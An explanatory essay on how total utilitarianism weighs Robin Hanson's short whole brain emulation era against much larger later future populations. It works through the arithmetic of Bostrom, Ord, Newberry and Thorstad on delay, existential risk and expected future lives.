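# How total utilitarianism weighs a whole brain emulation era against larger future populations

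## Whole brain emulation, the emulation era and total utilitarianism

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals as that brain did. The model, called an emulation, would behave as that person would. A good one would remember the person's childhood, share their opinions and be able to do their job.

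Nobody has built a whole brain emulation. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes the society that would follow if somebody did and emulations became cheap. He expects a period of perhaps one or two calendar years in which emulations make up most of the population and do most of the work. This period is the emulation era, and everything after it is the later future. Hanson says little about the later future beyond guessing that it may be even stranger.

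The scenario raises a problem in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Total utilitarianism, one of the simplest theories in the field, values an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. An era with up to trillions of minds adds a great deal to that total if their lives are good. But the era is short, and a civilisation that survives it might produce so many more lives that the era would account for only a tiny share of the total.

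### Copying, speed and ending

Unlike any earlier population, emulations are software and can be copied. An operator with spare hardware can load an emulation's stored state onto it, creating a second mind with the same memories and habits. The two then drift apart as their experiences differ. An emulation can learn a job once and then be copied a million times, with no need to train the copies. Hanson estimates that emulations could also afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experienced time, so they would lose only a few minutes of memory in a hardware failure.

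The operator also chooses how fast the mind runs. Hanson estimates that speeds could plausibly range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with hardware cost roughly proportional to speed. A subjective year is the amount of thinking and experience that an ordinary human has in one calendar year. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation experiences a subjective year in just under nine hours and a working life of a hundred subjective years in about five weeks. Because cost rises in proportion to speed, a given budget buys about the same number of subjective years whether it funds one mind at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed.

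Finally, the operator can stop an emulation. If its state is saved, someone can restart it later, but deletion is easy, and in Hanson's scenario it is routine. He calls a copy a "spur" if someone makes it for a task of a few hours and then ends it or slows it down. He expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as a stretch of life they chose not to remember rather than as a death, though they may be wrong.

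### The emulation era in Hanson's figures

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies textbook physics, economics and psychology, with competitive markets and little regulation as the default. Where he has no strong reason to prefer a particular number, he often picks a simple one. His figures are best read as a baseline for working out variations.

Most of the scenario follows from the effect of copying on wages. As long as an extra worker earns more than the hardware costs to rent, someone has a reason to make another copy, and each new copy lowers wages. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 humans have become the originals of competing emulations, and about 1,000 useful adjustments to those minds are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Economists would call this near-subsistence pay, and most humans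 lived at that level before industrialization. Emulations work long hours, perhaps twelve in each subjective day, but they don't go hungry or cold, because most live and work in virtual reality.

Competition also determines whose mind gets copied. If one surgeon or programmer is slightly better than all the others, employers can hire more copies of that person. Most emulations therefore descend from about a thousand people, whose ability and drive Hanson compares to those of Olympic medallists and heads of state. He estimates that there would be many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions. With a trillion emulations and a thousand originals, the average original would have a billion living copies.

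At any moment, most of these minds are spurs. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work because using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, and he thinks many of their tasks would take about a subjective hour. At the era's typical speed, about 1,000 times human speed, a subjective hour lasts 3.6 seconds of real time.

Emulated workers would typically run fast enough to finish their careers before their jobs changed, but slow enough to meet easily in virtual reality, where signals must travel between speakers in less than their reaction time. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore have to stay within about 15 kilometres of one another, roughly the width of a city. So the era takes place in a few very dense, very hot cities, with about half their volume filled by computers and half by cooling pipes, while ordinary humans live elsewhere on investment returns.

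The economy doubles every month or faster, and Hanson extrapolates from earlier eras of growth to estimate that the emulation era lasts one or two calendar years. He writes that this may seem like several millennia to typical emulations. At 1,000 times human speed it would be one to two thousand subjective years, so "several" is slightly too high, but the order of magnitude is right. Few minds would live through all of it. A spur lasts hours, and Hanson expects even long-lived emulations to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, after which they retire to a much slower speed.

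### Welfare, the zero level and the total view

Valuing such an era requires a way to add up the welfare of the lives in it. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, but the arithmetic below works with any of these. The zero level is the welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for its owner. A life above this level is worth living, and a life below it is worse for its owner than no life at all.

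The total view is the theory that one outcome is better than another if the sum of welfare over all lives in it is greater. If wᵢ stands for the lifetime welfare of individual i, the value of an outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = Σ wᵢ

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives. Total utilitarianism adds a rule of conduct to this ranking: the right act is the one that leads to the greatest V or, under uncertainty, the greatest expected V. A person can accept the ranking and reject the rule, for example by holding that some ways of raising V are forbidden.

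Three people are enough to show how the sum behaves. The units are arbitrary.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Third person | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: there is no third person | 50 | 50 | none | 100 |
| B: Cleo also lives | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| C: as B, but Cleo is born a thousand years later | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| D: as B, but Dov lives instead of Cleo | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| E: as B, but Cleo's life is a bad one | 40 | 40 | −30 | 50 |

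On the total view, B is better than A, even though Ada and Ben are both worse off in B and Cleo would have missed nothing had she never existed. B, C and D are equally good. The formula has no term for when someone lives, so moving Cleo's life by a thousand years doesn't change the total. An economist who discounted the future at one percent a year would divide her 30 points by about 20,000 over that time. The formula also has no term for who someone is, so 30 points count the same whether they belong to Cleo, Dov or a mind that runs on a computer.

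The formula depends heavily on where the zero level is set. Suppose the true zero is 15 points higher than the table assumes. Each life then loses 15 points. A's total falls from 100 to 70, and B's, with one more life, falls from 110 to 65, so A becomes the better outcome. This kind of mistake cancels out when two outcomes contain the same number of people, but if one contains a trillion extra minds on subsistence wages, it could turn a huge apparent gain into a huge loss.

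### Brain emulation at the end of 2026

Hanson guessed that when the first emulations arrived, every other kind of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving a substantial period of high demand for emulated labour. Instead, other kinds of AI have advanced first. The systems now in wide use came from machine learning, in which a network of simple units adjusts itself to large amounts of data, not from brain scans. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes their architecture as fundamentally different from that of brains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people in all areas, treats brain emulation as an alternative route with its own bottlenecks, while most forecasting concerns machine learning.

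Whole brain emulation is still a research goal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. They distinguish emulation, which matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, from simulation, which may match them by any means. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

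An emulation needs a recording of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a model that fits the two together. Scientists don't have all three for any animal. The best recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues found cover about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half of the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells in it.

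In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map by number of neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling it as still out of reach.

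Some headlines from 2026 suggest faster progress than this, but lifelike walking in a virtual animal is weak evidence that a model reproduces the real animal's brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons connected to a simulated body, which walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. The company acknowledges that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, that the visual input hardly affects behaviour, and that the walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team trained a network built on a worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly's body, which suggests that a virtual fly can walk without a model of the fly's own wiring.

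At human scale the gap is wider. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. It would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach the typical speed in Hanson's scenario.

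Forecasts put the first human emulation decades away. Schons guesses the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a timescale of a few decades, and the 2026 forecasting review cites a probability of about 50 percent by 2064, which it credits to the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic humans without anyone's memories or personality. Such models would not be enough for the economy Hanson describes, which is built on copies of a thousand exceptional people.

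It also needs far cheaper hardware. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate of 20,000 top-end GPUs for one emulation at human speed, so all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could support about 2,000 emulations. According to the memo, the hardest missing piece is the set of rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. Without those rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories, and it is hard to see how it could have anything like a human life. The memo concludes that general AI will almost certainly come first, with human emulation at least about a year behind it even if AI then does the research. In that case, the first emulations would enter an economy where other machines could already do the work, and the boom in emulated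 labour central to Hanson's scenario might never happen.

### Other digital minds

The ethical question does not depend on that boom. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built another way, and the points above about copying, speed and ending apply to all digital minds. The total view counts only the welfare of each life.

Some evidence about how likely such a population is comes from a survey of opinion. Early in 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025, *Futures with Digital Minds*) asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle, 20 percent that one would exist by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. Respondents thought the first would most likely be a machine-learning system.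 If it was, and it arrived by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its arrival. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take the subject seriously were probably overrepresented in the sample, and the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, growth from nothing to the welfare capacity of a billion humans in five years would be the same kind of event Hanson describes, on a smaller scale.

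Replacing emulations with other digital minds makes welfare harder to estimate. An emulation would inherit a human psychology, which gives at least a rough idea of what would be good or bad for it. A mind produced by machine learning provides no such guide, and it may not be a mind at all, since the respondents considered brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience. A program with no welfare adds nothing to V, however many copies are running. Hanson's version therefore remains easier to calculate with, because he supplied numbers and human lives are available for comparison.

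The problem has the same structure for either kind of mind. A civilisation goes through a few years in which more minds may be alive at once than ever before, and then, if nothing destroys it, continues for a very long time. The problem is to decide how much those few years matter, given what may follow them.

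## The argument that the later future outweighs the emulation era

In the chapter *Choices* of *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks whether the emulation era would be good or bad. He writes that the question is simple for many people, because they care little about anything beyond the near future, so the era is worth nothing to them however it turns out. Others care mainly about the very distant future, and to them the era matters mainly because it might influence later ages. Hanson puts that influence outside the scope of his book and evaluates the era by itself.

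Hanson first applies the standard most people seem to use. In a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, people evaluating possible versions of 2050 cared most about whether people would be honest, warm, caring and friendly. They gave a little weight to self-discipline, equality and the environment, and less to population, pleasure, wealth, disease or scientific progress. Hanson suggests that people think about distant futures abstractly, and that abstract moral thinking partly serves to make a good impression on others. He also applies a utilitarian standard, the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. He judges that the emulation era does well on both standards, and that it does well on the utilitarian one because productive people tend to be happier.

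Neither standard is the total view. The people in the study gave little weight to population or pleasure, which are close to the two quantities a total utilitarian would multiply. Hanson's utilitarian standard counts only the number of lives during the era, so it gives a life barely worth living the same weight as a wonderful one and leaves out all later lives.

Even so, Hanson values the era partly for what could follow it. Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016) reports that he scored extinction at 2 and reaching the emulation stage at 5, because a civilisation that got that far would have a decent chance of going further.

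### Four premises and a formula

Total utilitarians cannot stop counting at the end of the era. Their argument about it has four premises:

1. The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, whenever that welfare occurs.
2. The later future would hold vastly more lives than the emulation era.
3. Those later lives would, on average, be worth living.
4. Choices made in the emulation era, or about it, can change the later future.

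The conclusion is that the emulation era matters mainly through its effects on what follows.

Little of this argument is specific to emulations. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill use similar premises to argue that an option's effects on the very long run largely determine how good it is. They assume that the future is vast and that all consequences matter equally, then answer the objection that nobody can predictably influence events so far in the future.

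In symbols, the value at stake is

V = n_e w_e + n_f w_f

where n_e is the amount of life in the emulation era, w_e is its average welfare, and n_f and w_f are the same quantities for the later future. Because emulations run at different speeds, it makes sense to measure life in units of 100 subjective years, or life-equivalents. The formula leaves out lives that are over before anyone makes the choice, since they add the same amount to every option.

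Suppose a trillion emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed for one year. They would live 10^15 subjective years, or 10^13 life-equivalents at 100 years per life. *Moral demands and the far future*, by Mogensen, uses a figure from Bostrom for the later future: if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports at least a billion people, there will be at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. This is a modest future, with no space settlement or digital minds. If average welfare is the same in both periods, the emulation era contains about 0.1 percent of the total welfare.

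In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value that humanity produces per year against time, so that total value is the area under the curve. The ratio of the future's value to that of a shorter period is then the ratio of their average values per year multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Ord thinks both factors could be enormous when the shorter period is the present century. But the emulation era produces 10^13 life-equivalents in its single year, while the modest later future produces 10^7 a year, a million times fewer. The later future has more total value only because it lasts a billion times as long.

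The argument therefore depends on the words "whenever that welfare occurs" in premise 1. With a discount of one percent a year, even an endless future is worth only about a hundred times what it produces in one year. The modest later future would shrink to 10^9 life-equivalents, a ten-thousandth of the emulation era, and the argument would fail. Ord rejects such discounts. He says economists have good reasons to discount money, since it can earn interest and later recipients may be richer, but that those reasons do not apply to welfare itself. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to someone else.

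Premise 2 is about the number of lives, though total welfare could in principle be large without many lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) mentions the possibility of a single individual spanning a galaxy, but notes that the futures longtermists most want to bring about contain very many individuals with lives worth living.

Premise 3 determines the sign of the second term. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calls it a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation that could provide good conditions might not do so. If w_f were negative, the later future could still outweigh the era, and the era might still matter mainly through its effects. But the recommendation would reverse, because a total utilitarian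 would then want fewer of those later lives.

### When the later future decides a choice

Someone choosing between options A and B needs the difference between two totals:

V_A − V_B = (change in n_e w_e) + (change in n_f w_f)

If both changes have the same sign, the same option is better for both the era and the later future, so there is no trade-off. If the changes have opposite signs and the later one is larger in magnitude, the second term decides the ranking. If A and B lead to identical later futures, the second change is zero and the size of n_f does not affect the ranking.

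Nobody knows whether there will be a later future. If p is the probability that there will be, the expected value is n_e w_e + p n_f w_f. The table below applies the illustrative numbers above to invented options. It assumes that later lives have an average welfare of 1 and, initially, that the later future has a 50% chance of happening. The last three columns are in trillions of welfare units.

| Option | w_e | p | Welfare in the era | Expected later welfare | Expected V |
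|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 50% | 10 | 5,000 | 5,010 |
| Shorter working hours | 1.5 | 50% | 15 | 5,000 | 5,015 |
| Safety checks | 1 | 50.1% | 10 | 5,010 | 5,020 |
| Forced safety work | −1 | 50.4% | −10 | 5,040 | 5,030 |

Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point adds ten trillion units, as much as all the welfare in the era under "No change". Safety checks therefore rank above shorter working hours, even though shorter hours make every emulated life in the table 50% better. Shorter hours still rank above no change, because those two options differ only in the era's own welfare.

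### Small shares, large effects and acceptable harm

People can draw three different claims from these figures:

- The era holds a small share of all value.
- The era's effects on the later future matter more than the welfare within it.
- Harm within the era is acceptable for the sake of later gains.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, but each step needs something extra.

The emulation era's small share of the total does not by itself make later effects more important. An hour in a dentist's chair is about one part in 700,000 of an 80-year life. If the treatment will have the same lasting results with or without an anaesthetic, the choice affects only the pain during that hour. Similarly, if nobody in the emulation era could alter the later future, the best policy would be whichever made emulated lives go best, even if those lives were a billionth of the total.

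Premise 4 fills this gap. Mogensen argues that because future people so greatly outnumber present ones, the value of any outcome depends almost entirely on the long run, so differences between options are far more sensitive to the probabilities of long-term outcomes than to short-term events. That follows only if the options change those probabilities enough. In a note, Mogensen sets aside the question of whether people can be confident enough of influencing the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill devote a section to this question and discuss possible ways to exert such influence, including reducing the risk of extinction, steering civilisation towards one lasting state rather than another, and funding research into what would help. Whether the emulation era offers such opportunities is a factual question that cannot be settled by estimating n_f.

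Later effects could also matter more when choosing between options, even if the emulation era held most of the total value. If every available option left emulations equally well off, the options would differ in value only because of their later effects.

Concluding that the harm is acceptable takes a different kind of step, because it requires a rule of conduct as well as a ranking of outcomes. "Forced safety work" has the highest expected value in the table, and it achieves this by giving ten trillion life-equivalents an average welfare below zero. Total utilitarianism would recommend it if there were no better option. Someone who accepts the total view's ranking but not the utilitarian rule of conduct could agree that the result is better and still hold that nobody may treat people that way to get it. Ord says explicitly that his framework measures only how much value is at stake and does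 not cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules.

Philosophers have tried to connect the ranking to a duty without assuming utilitarianism. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, distinguishes axiological longtermism, which concerns which options are best, from deontic longtermism, which concerns what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill use a stakes-sensitivity principle to get from the first to the second. As *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes it, the principle requires a near-best choice when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and there are "no serious side-constraints". A side-constraint is a moral limit on what someone may do in pursuit of a good result, such as a ban on forced labour. The principle could therefore support safety checks, but it does not support forced safety work.

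Accepting the harm would require a stronger principle. One candidate comes from moderate deontology, which holds that constraints are real but sufficiently high stakes can override them. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* appeals to that view to show how modest the original principle is. Karri Heikkinen objects that even the original principle conflicts with theories that wholly or partly rule out adding up many people's smaller claims against one person's larger claim.

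A small percentage also gives a poor idea of how much harm is involved. In scores reported in an Econlib post, Hanson gave 4.9 to a future in which biological humans die out a year after civilisation reaches the emulation stage, only 0.1 below the score for reaching that stage. The post's author objects that this makes imminent human extinction a minor drawback of progress.

### Delay and risk in *Astronomical Waste*

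The best-known calculation of this type, by Bostrom, estimates how many potential lives are lost if humanity settles space later. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and estimates that a computer built around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second. If a human brain requires 10^17 operations per second, those computers could run 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay then loses about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second. On that lower estimate, less than one second of delay loses as many lives as the entire emulation era contains in the illustrative case.

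The phrase "astronomical waste" in Bostrom's title refers to this loss from delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use it for the loss if humanity never expands into space.

The figures look like an argument for the fastest possible technological progress, and Bostrom acknowledges this before arguing for the opposite priority. Delay loses a slice of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled future would produce a constant amount of value each year for T years, and would come about with probability p. A delay of d years costs a fraction d/T of that future. Raising the probability by Δp is worth the same as avoiding that delay when

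d = T × Δp / p

Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, and the chance of avoiding extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential is already close to 1, then raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years. The acceptable delay is longer if the future is longer or the starting chance is lower, which is why Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He concludes that total utilitarians should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict.

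By the same equation, a delay of one or two years, as long as the whole emulation era, is worth accepting if it produces an absolute reduction in existential risk of more than one or two in a billion. The calculation doesn't support a delay that leaves the risk unchanged. In one extra year, a typical emulation could spend about a thousand subjective years looking for mistakes, although slow physical experiments would take as long as ever.

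The priority on safety depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom notes in the 2003 paper that someone concerned with existing people would give speed more weight, since those people have to survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026) calculates a similar trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If superintelligent AI would extend remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97 percent.

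Whether delay reduces total value depends on how humanity's future ends. Ord finds that if the end date is fixed, for instance by the death of the sun, moving all progress forward by a short time δt changes total value by about (v_τ − v_0) δt, where v_0 is the value produced per year now and v_τ is the value produced per year at the end. Humanity spends that much less time at the present level and that much more at the final level. If humanity instead dies of something it invents, faster progress brings that invention forward too, so humanity only loses some time at the present level. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

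Ord's formula gives an odd result for the emulation era because v_0 is so high. If the era is followed by the modest later future, with 10^7 lives a year and a fixed end date, prolonging the era by a year at the same population would add 10^13 life-equivalents at the start and remove 10^7 at the end. If the emulated lives were good, waiting would be a large gain even if it did not improve safety. One percentage point on the chance of that later future is worth 10^14 lives, which equals ten more years of the emulation era, far fewer than Bostrom's ten million. His ratio returns if the later future fills the supercluster with computed minds, because it would then produce 10^36 lives a year, and an extra year of the era would make up for almost none of the year lost at the end. The modest case is also hard to believe as a sequel to the emulation era, since a civilisation that had supported a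 trillion fast minds would have to lose or give up the technology to end up with a billion people.

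## How many lives each period would contain

The benchmark is the year-long era used in the calculations above, in which a trillion emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and between them live 10^15 subjective years, or 10^13 life-equivalents.

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion (10^11) people have ever lived. The benchmark year would contain a hundred times as many life-equivalents. The gap is wider than this because most people in the past died young. If people lived 30 years on average, all of human history comes to about 3 × 10^10 life-equivalents, and the benchmark year would contain more than 300 times as many.

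The benchmark is generous. Hanson's more confident estimate is "many billions" of emulations, and ten billion would produce only 10^11 life-equivalents. The benchmark's energy demand is also a problem. A trillion minds at 1,000 times human speed need as much computing as 10^15 minds at human speed, and a human brain uses about 20 watts. If the hardware were as efficient as a brain, the population would draw 20,000 terawatts, about an eighth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hanson's scenario puts most of the emulations in a few cities, so the benchmark probably requires hardware much more efficient than a brain.

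### Growth during the era

The benchmark assumes a constant population, but Hanson expects the economy to double every month or faster, mainly because operators keep making more emulations. A trillion would then be the population at the end of the era, with far fewer before that. Suppose the population experiences R subjective years per calendar year at its peak and has been doubling every D years. At a time t years before the peak, the rate was R × 2^(−t/D). Adding up all the earlier moments gives

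total = R × D / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With R = 10^15 and D = 1/12 of a year, the total is 1.2 × 10^14 subjective years, or 1.2 × 10^12 life-equivalents. That is about an eighth of the benchmark.

Half of that total falls in the final month. For a given peak population, a two-year era would therefore contain less than 0.1% more life-equivalents than a one-year era. A pause in growth would add more, about 8 × 10^11 life-equivalents for each extra month at the peak. Slower population growth would also raise the total. If half the economic growth came from better technology and half from extra emulations, the population would double every two months and the total would rise to 2.4 × 10^12.

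### Why one or two years

Hanson estimates the length of the era from the growth rates of earlier ones. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Each era so far has contained roughly seven to ten doublings. Ten doublings at that rate would take between seven months and a little over two years, after which the economy might be ready for another transition.

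This is an extrapolation from three eras and two transitions, and Hanson acknowledges that the regularities behind it are poorly understood. The calculation uses no facts specific to emulations.

Some critics think the era would last only hours, because emulations would quickly invent the AI that replaces them. If somebody ran a million copies of the best AI researchers at a million times human speed, and each copy was 100 times as productive as an average researcher before the speedup, they would work 10^11 times as fast as a thousand average researchers. They would finish three centuries of that group's research in a tenth of a second.

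Hanson replies that research has diminishing returns. In some measured cases, progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, and most innovation happens outside formal research. He adds that faster emulations need more hardware, so the project would need as much hardware as a trillion emulations at human speed. His own estimate starts from the past rate of AI progress, at which he thought reaching human level would take two to four centuries. If emulations arrived halfway through, about ten doublings of the economy would remain. Even if emulations made AI research advance twice as fast relative to everything else, five doublings would be left.

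The square root alone would not prevent the era from ending early. It reduces a speed-up of 10^11 to about 300,000, which would still compress three centuries of research into about eight hours. The amount of hardware the project needs is a better reply, but it gets weaker as the economy grows. Ten doublings before the benchmark's peak, the project would take all the hardware running emulations. At the peak it would take only a thousandth of it, and somebody would probably have enough hardware before then. An early end would remove most of the era's population, because most of it would come late in the era. If the era stopped after five of its ten doublings, it would contain about 4 × 10^10 life-equivalents, close to the figure for all of human history.

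Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries was also far too long. Because other AI is advancing first, his ten doublings now describe what an emulation economy could do under his assumptions, but are a poor forecast of how long one would last.

### Newberry's 10^30

Newberry's report estimates the expected number of future lives, counted in human-life-equivalents. For each of several scenarios, he multiplies how long civilisation would last by its carrying capacity, the number of lives the available resources could support per century.

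For a humanity that stays on Earth, he assumes a population of 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, and a duration of a million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species. This gives about 10^14 lives. If humanity settles the Solar System, he assumes that energy limits the population. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, enough for roughly 2 × 10^19 people, and he expects such a civilisation to last 2.5 billion years on average. One percent of the Sun's output could run about 10^23 digital minds at 20 watts each.

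| Where civilisation lives | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^13 to 10^16 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All galaxies within reach | 10^45 | 10^54 |

To get an expected number of lives, Newberry has to weight each scenario by its probability. He argues that every scenario deserves a non-negligible probability, but he leaves readers to choose the probabilities and enter them in an online model. He concludes that the future holds about 10^30 lives in expectation, but he doesn't publish the probabilities behind that figure.

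The headline figure of 10^30 is hard to derive from his scenarios. A one-in-a-million chance of a digital civilisation across the Milky Way would by itself contribute 10^39 lives. For the total to stay at 10^30, that scenario could have a probability of at most 10^−15, and the largest scenario at most 10^−24, both negligible by any ordinary standard. The figure does match the number of digital lives in the Solar System scenario, but it is safer to treat it as a cautious round number than as the result of a calculation.

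Greaves and MacAskill, who reuse most of these scenarios, explain that the probabilities of the smaller ones hardly matter, because the scenarios differ by so many powers of ten that the largest one with any real chance supplies nearly all of the expected total. In their example, a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, however the remaining probability is divided. They think any reasonable estimate of expected future lives is at least 10^24, but they also run their argument with 10^18 and 10^14 so that it doesn't depend entirely on small chances of enormous futures. Greaves and Tarsney give 10^16 as a typical low-end estimate in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

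The only probabilities Newberry gives are those of an imaginary sceptic, who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The sceptic also expects only a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds, although the same resources can support a billion times as many digital lives as biological ones. Newberry reports that even the sceptic should expect 10^28 lives, but these inputs don't produce that number. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27 lives gives 10^23 expected lives, and digital minds add only a tenth of a percent. Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors, and this looks like one. But 10^23 is still ten billion times the benchmark.

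If there are 10^30 later lives, the benchmark for the emulation era is one part in 10^17 of that number, which is about the ratio of one second to three billion years. Correcting for growth reduces the one second to about an eighth of a second.

### Where the ranking turns

The emulation era can contain more life-equivalents than the later future only if that future is far smaller than this. A population of ten billion on Earth for a million years, with each life lasting a century, would make 10^10 × 10^4 = 10^14 life-equivalents, only ten times the benchmark. That population would take 100,000 years to match the benchmark and about 12,000 years to match the figure corrected for growth.

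It might not last that long. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates several well-known estimates of the future population on the assumption that humanity faces a constant risk of extinction. If N people would live in each century and the risk per century is r, the expected number of future lives is

N × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = N(1 − r)/r

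With ten billion people and an extinction risk of 1 percent per century, the expected number of future lives is about 10^12. That is a tenth of the benchmark and slightly less than the era's total after the correction for growth. The break-even risk is about 0.1 percent per century for the benchmark and 0.8 percent for the corrected figure. Whether the Earth stays habitable for a million years or a billion makes no difference, because at a constant risk of 1 percent per century there is almost no chance that anyone would survive even the first million.

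The table below gives the expected number of later lives at different levels of risk. The first and third rows follow Thorstad's figures. The second row applies the same formula to a civilisation that keeps as much computing power as the benchmark uses and stays on Earth for up to a million years.

| Later population | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people on Earth | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
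| Benchmark computing power, kept running | 4 × 10^15 | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Settled Solar System, biological humans | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^27 |

Extinction risk puts the emulation era ahead only in the first row. Even at a risk of 20 percent per century, a settled Solar System has four million times as many expected lives as the benchmark. That figure is too favourable because it assumes full capacity from the first century, and Thorstad acknowledges that the population would be concentrated much later. At that risk, humanity has only an 11 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and it would have to do most of its settling in that time.

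The second row matters more for the comparison with the emulation era. If the era's successors kept its hardware running and filled it with minds that have welfare, they would match the benchmark every year. The era would contain more lives than all later periods combined only if nearly all of that capacity disappeared or ran programs with no welfare, and humanity also stayed small or died out fairly soon.

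### Thorstad on risk and population

Thorstad mainly disputes the value that Bostrom and others put on reducing existential risk. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom used his figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth to calculate that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives. Thorstad agrees that this is correct for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in the billion years. But people now alive mostly affect the risk in their own century, and a very small reduction in cumulative risk can require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n, where r is the risk in each century. For even a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries, r has to stay below about two in a million. Ord estimates the risk for the present century at about one in six.

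Other dangers also limit how many lives a single success can save. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century, and people cut it to 19 percent for just one century. By Thorstad's formula, the expected gain is 0.01 × N/r, or 500 million lives when N is ten billion. If nothing else threatened the million-year future on Earth, the same percentage point would be worth 10^12 lives, 2,000 times as many. A higher background risk therefore makes each percentage point worth less, even though high risk is usually offered as a reason to work on safety.

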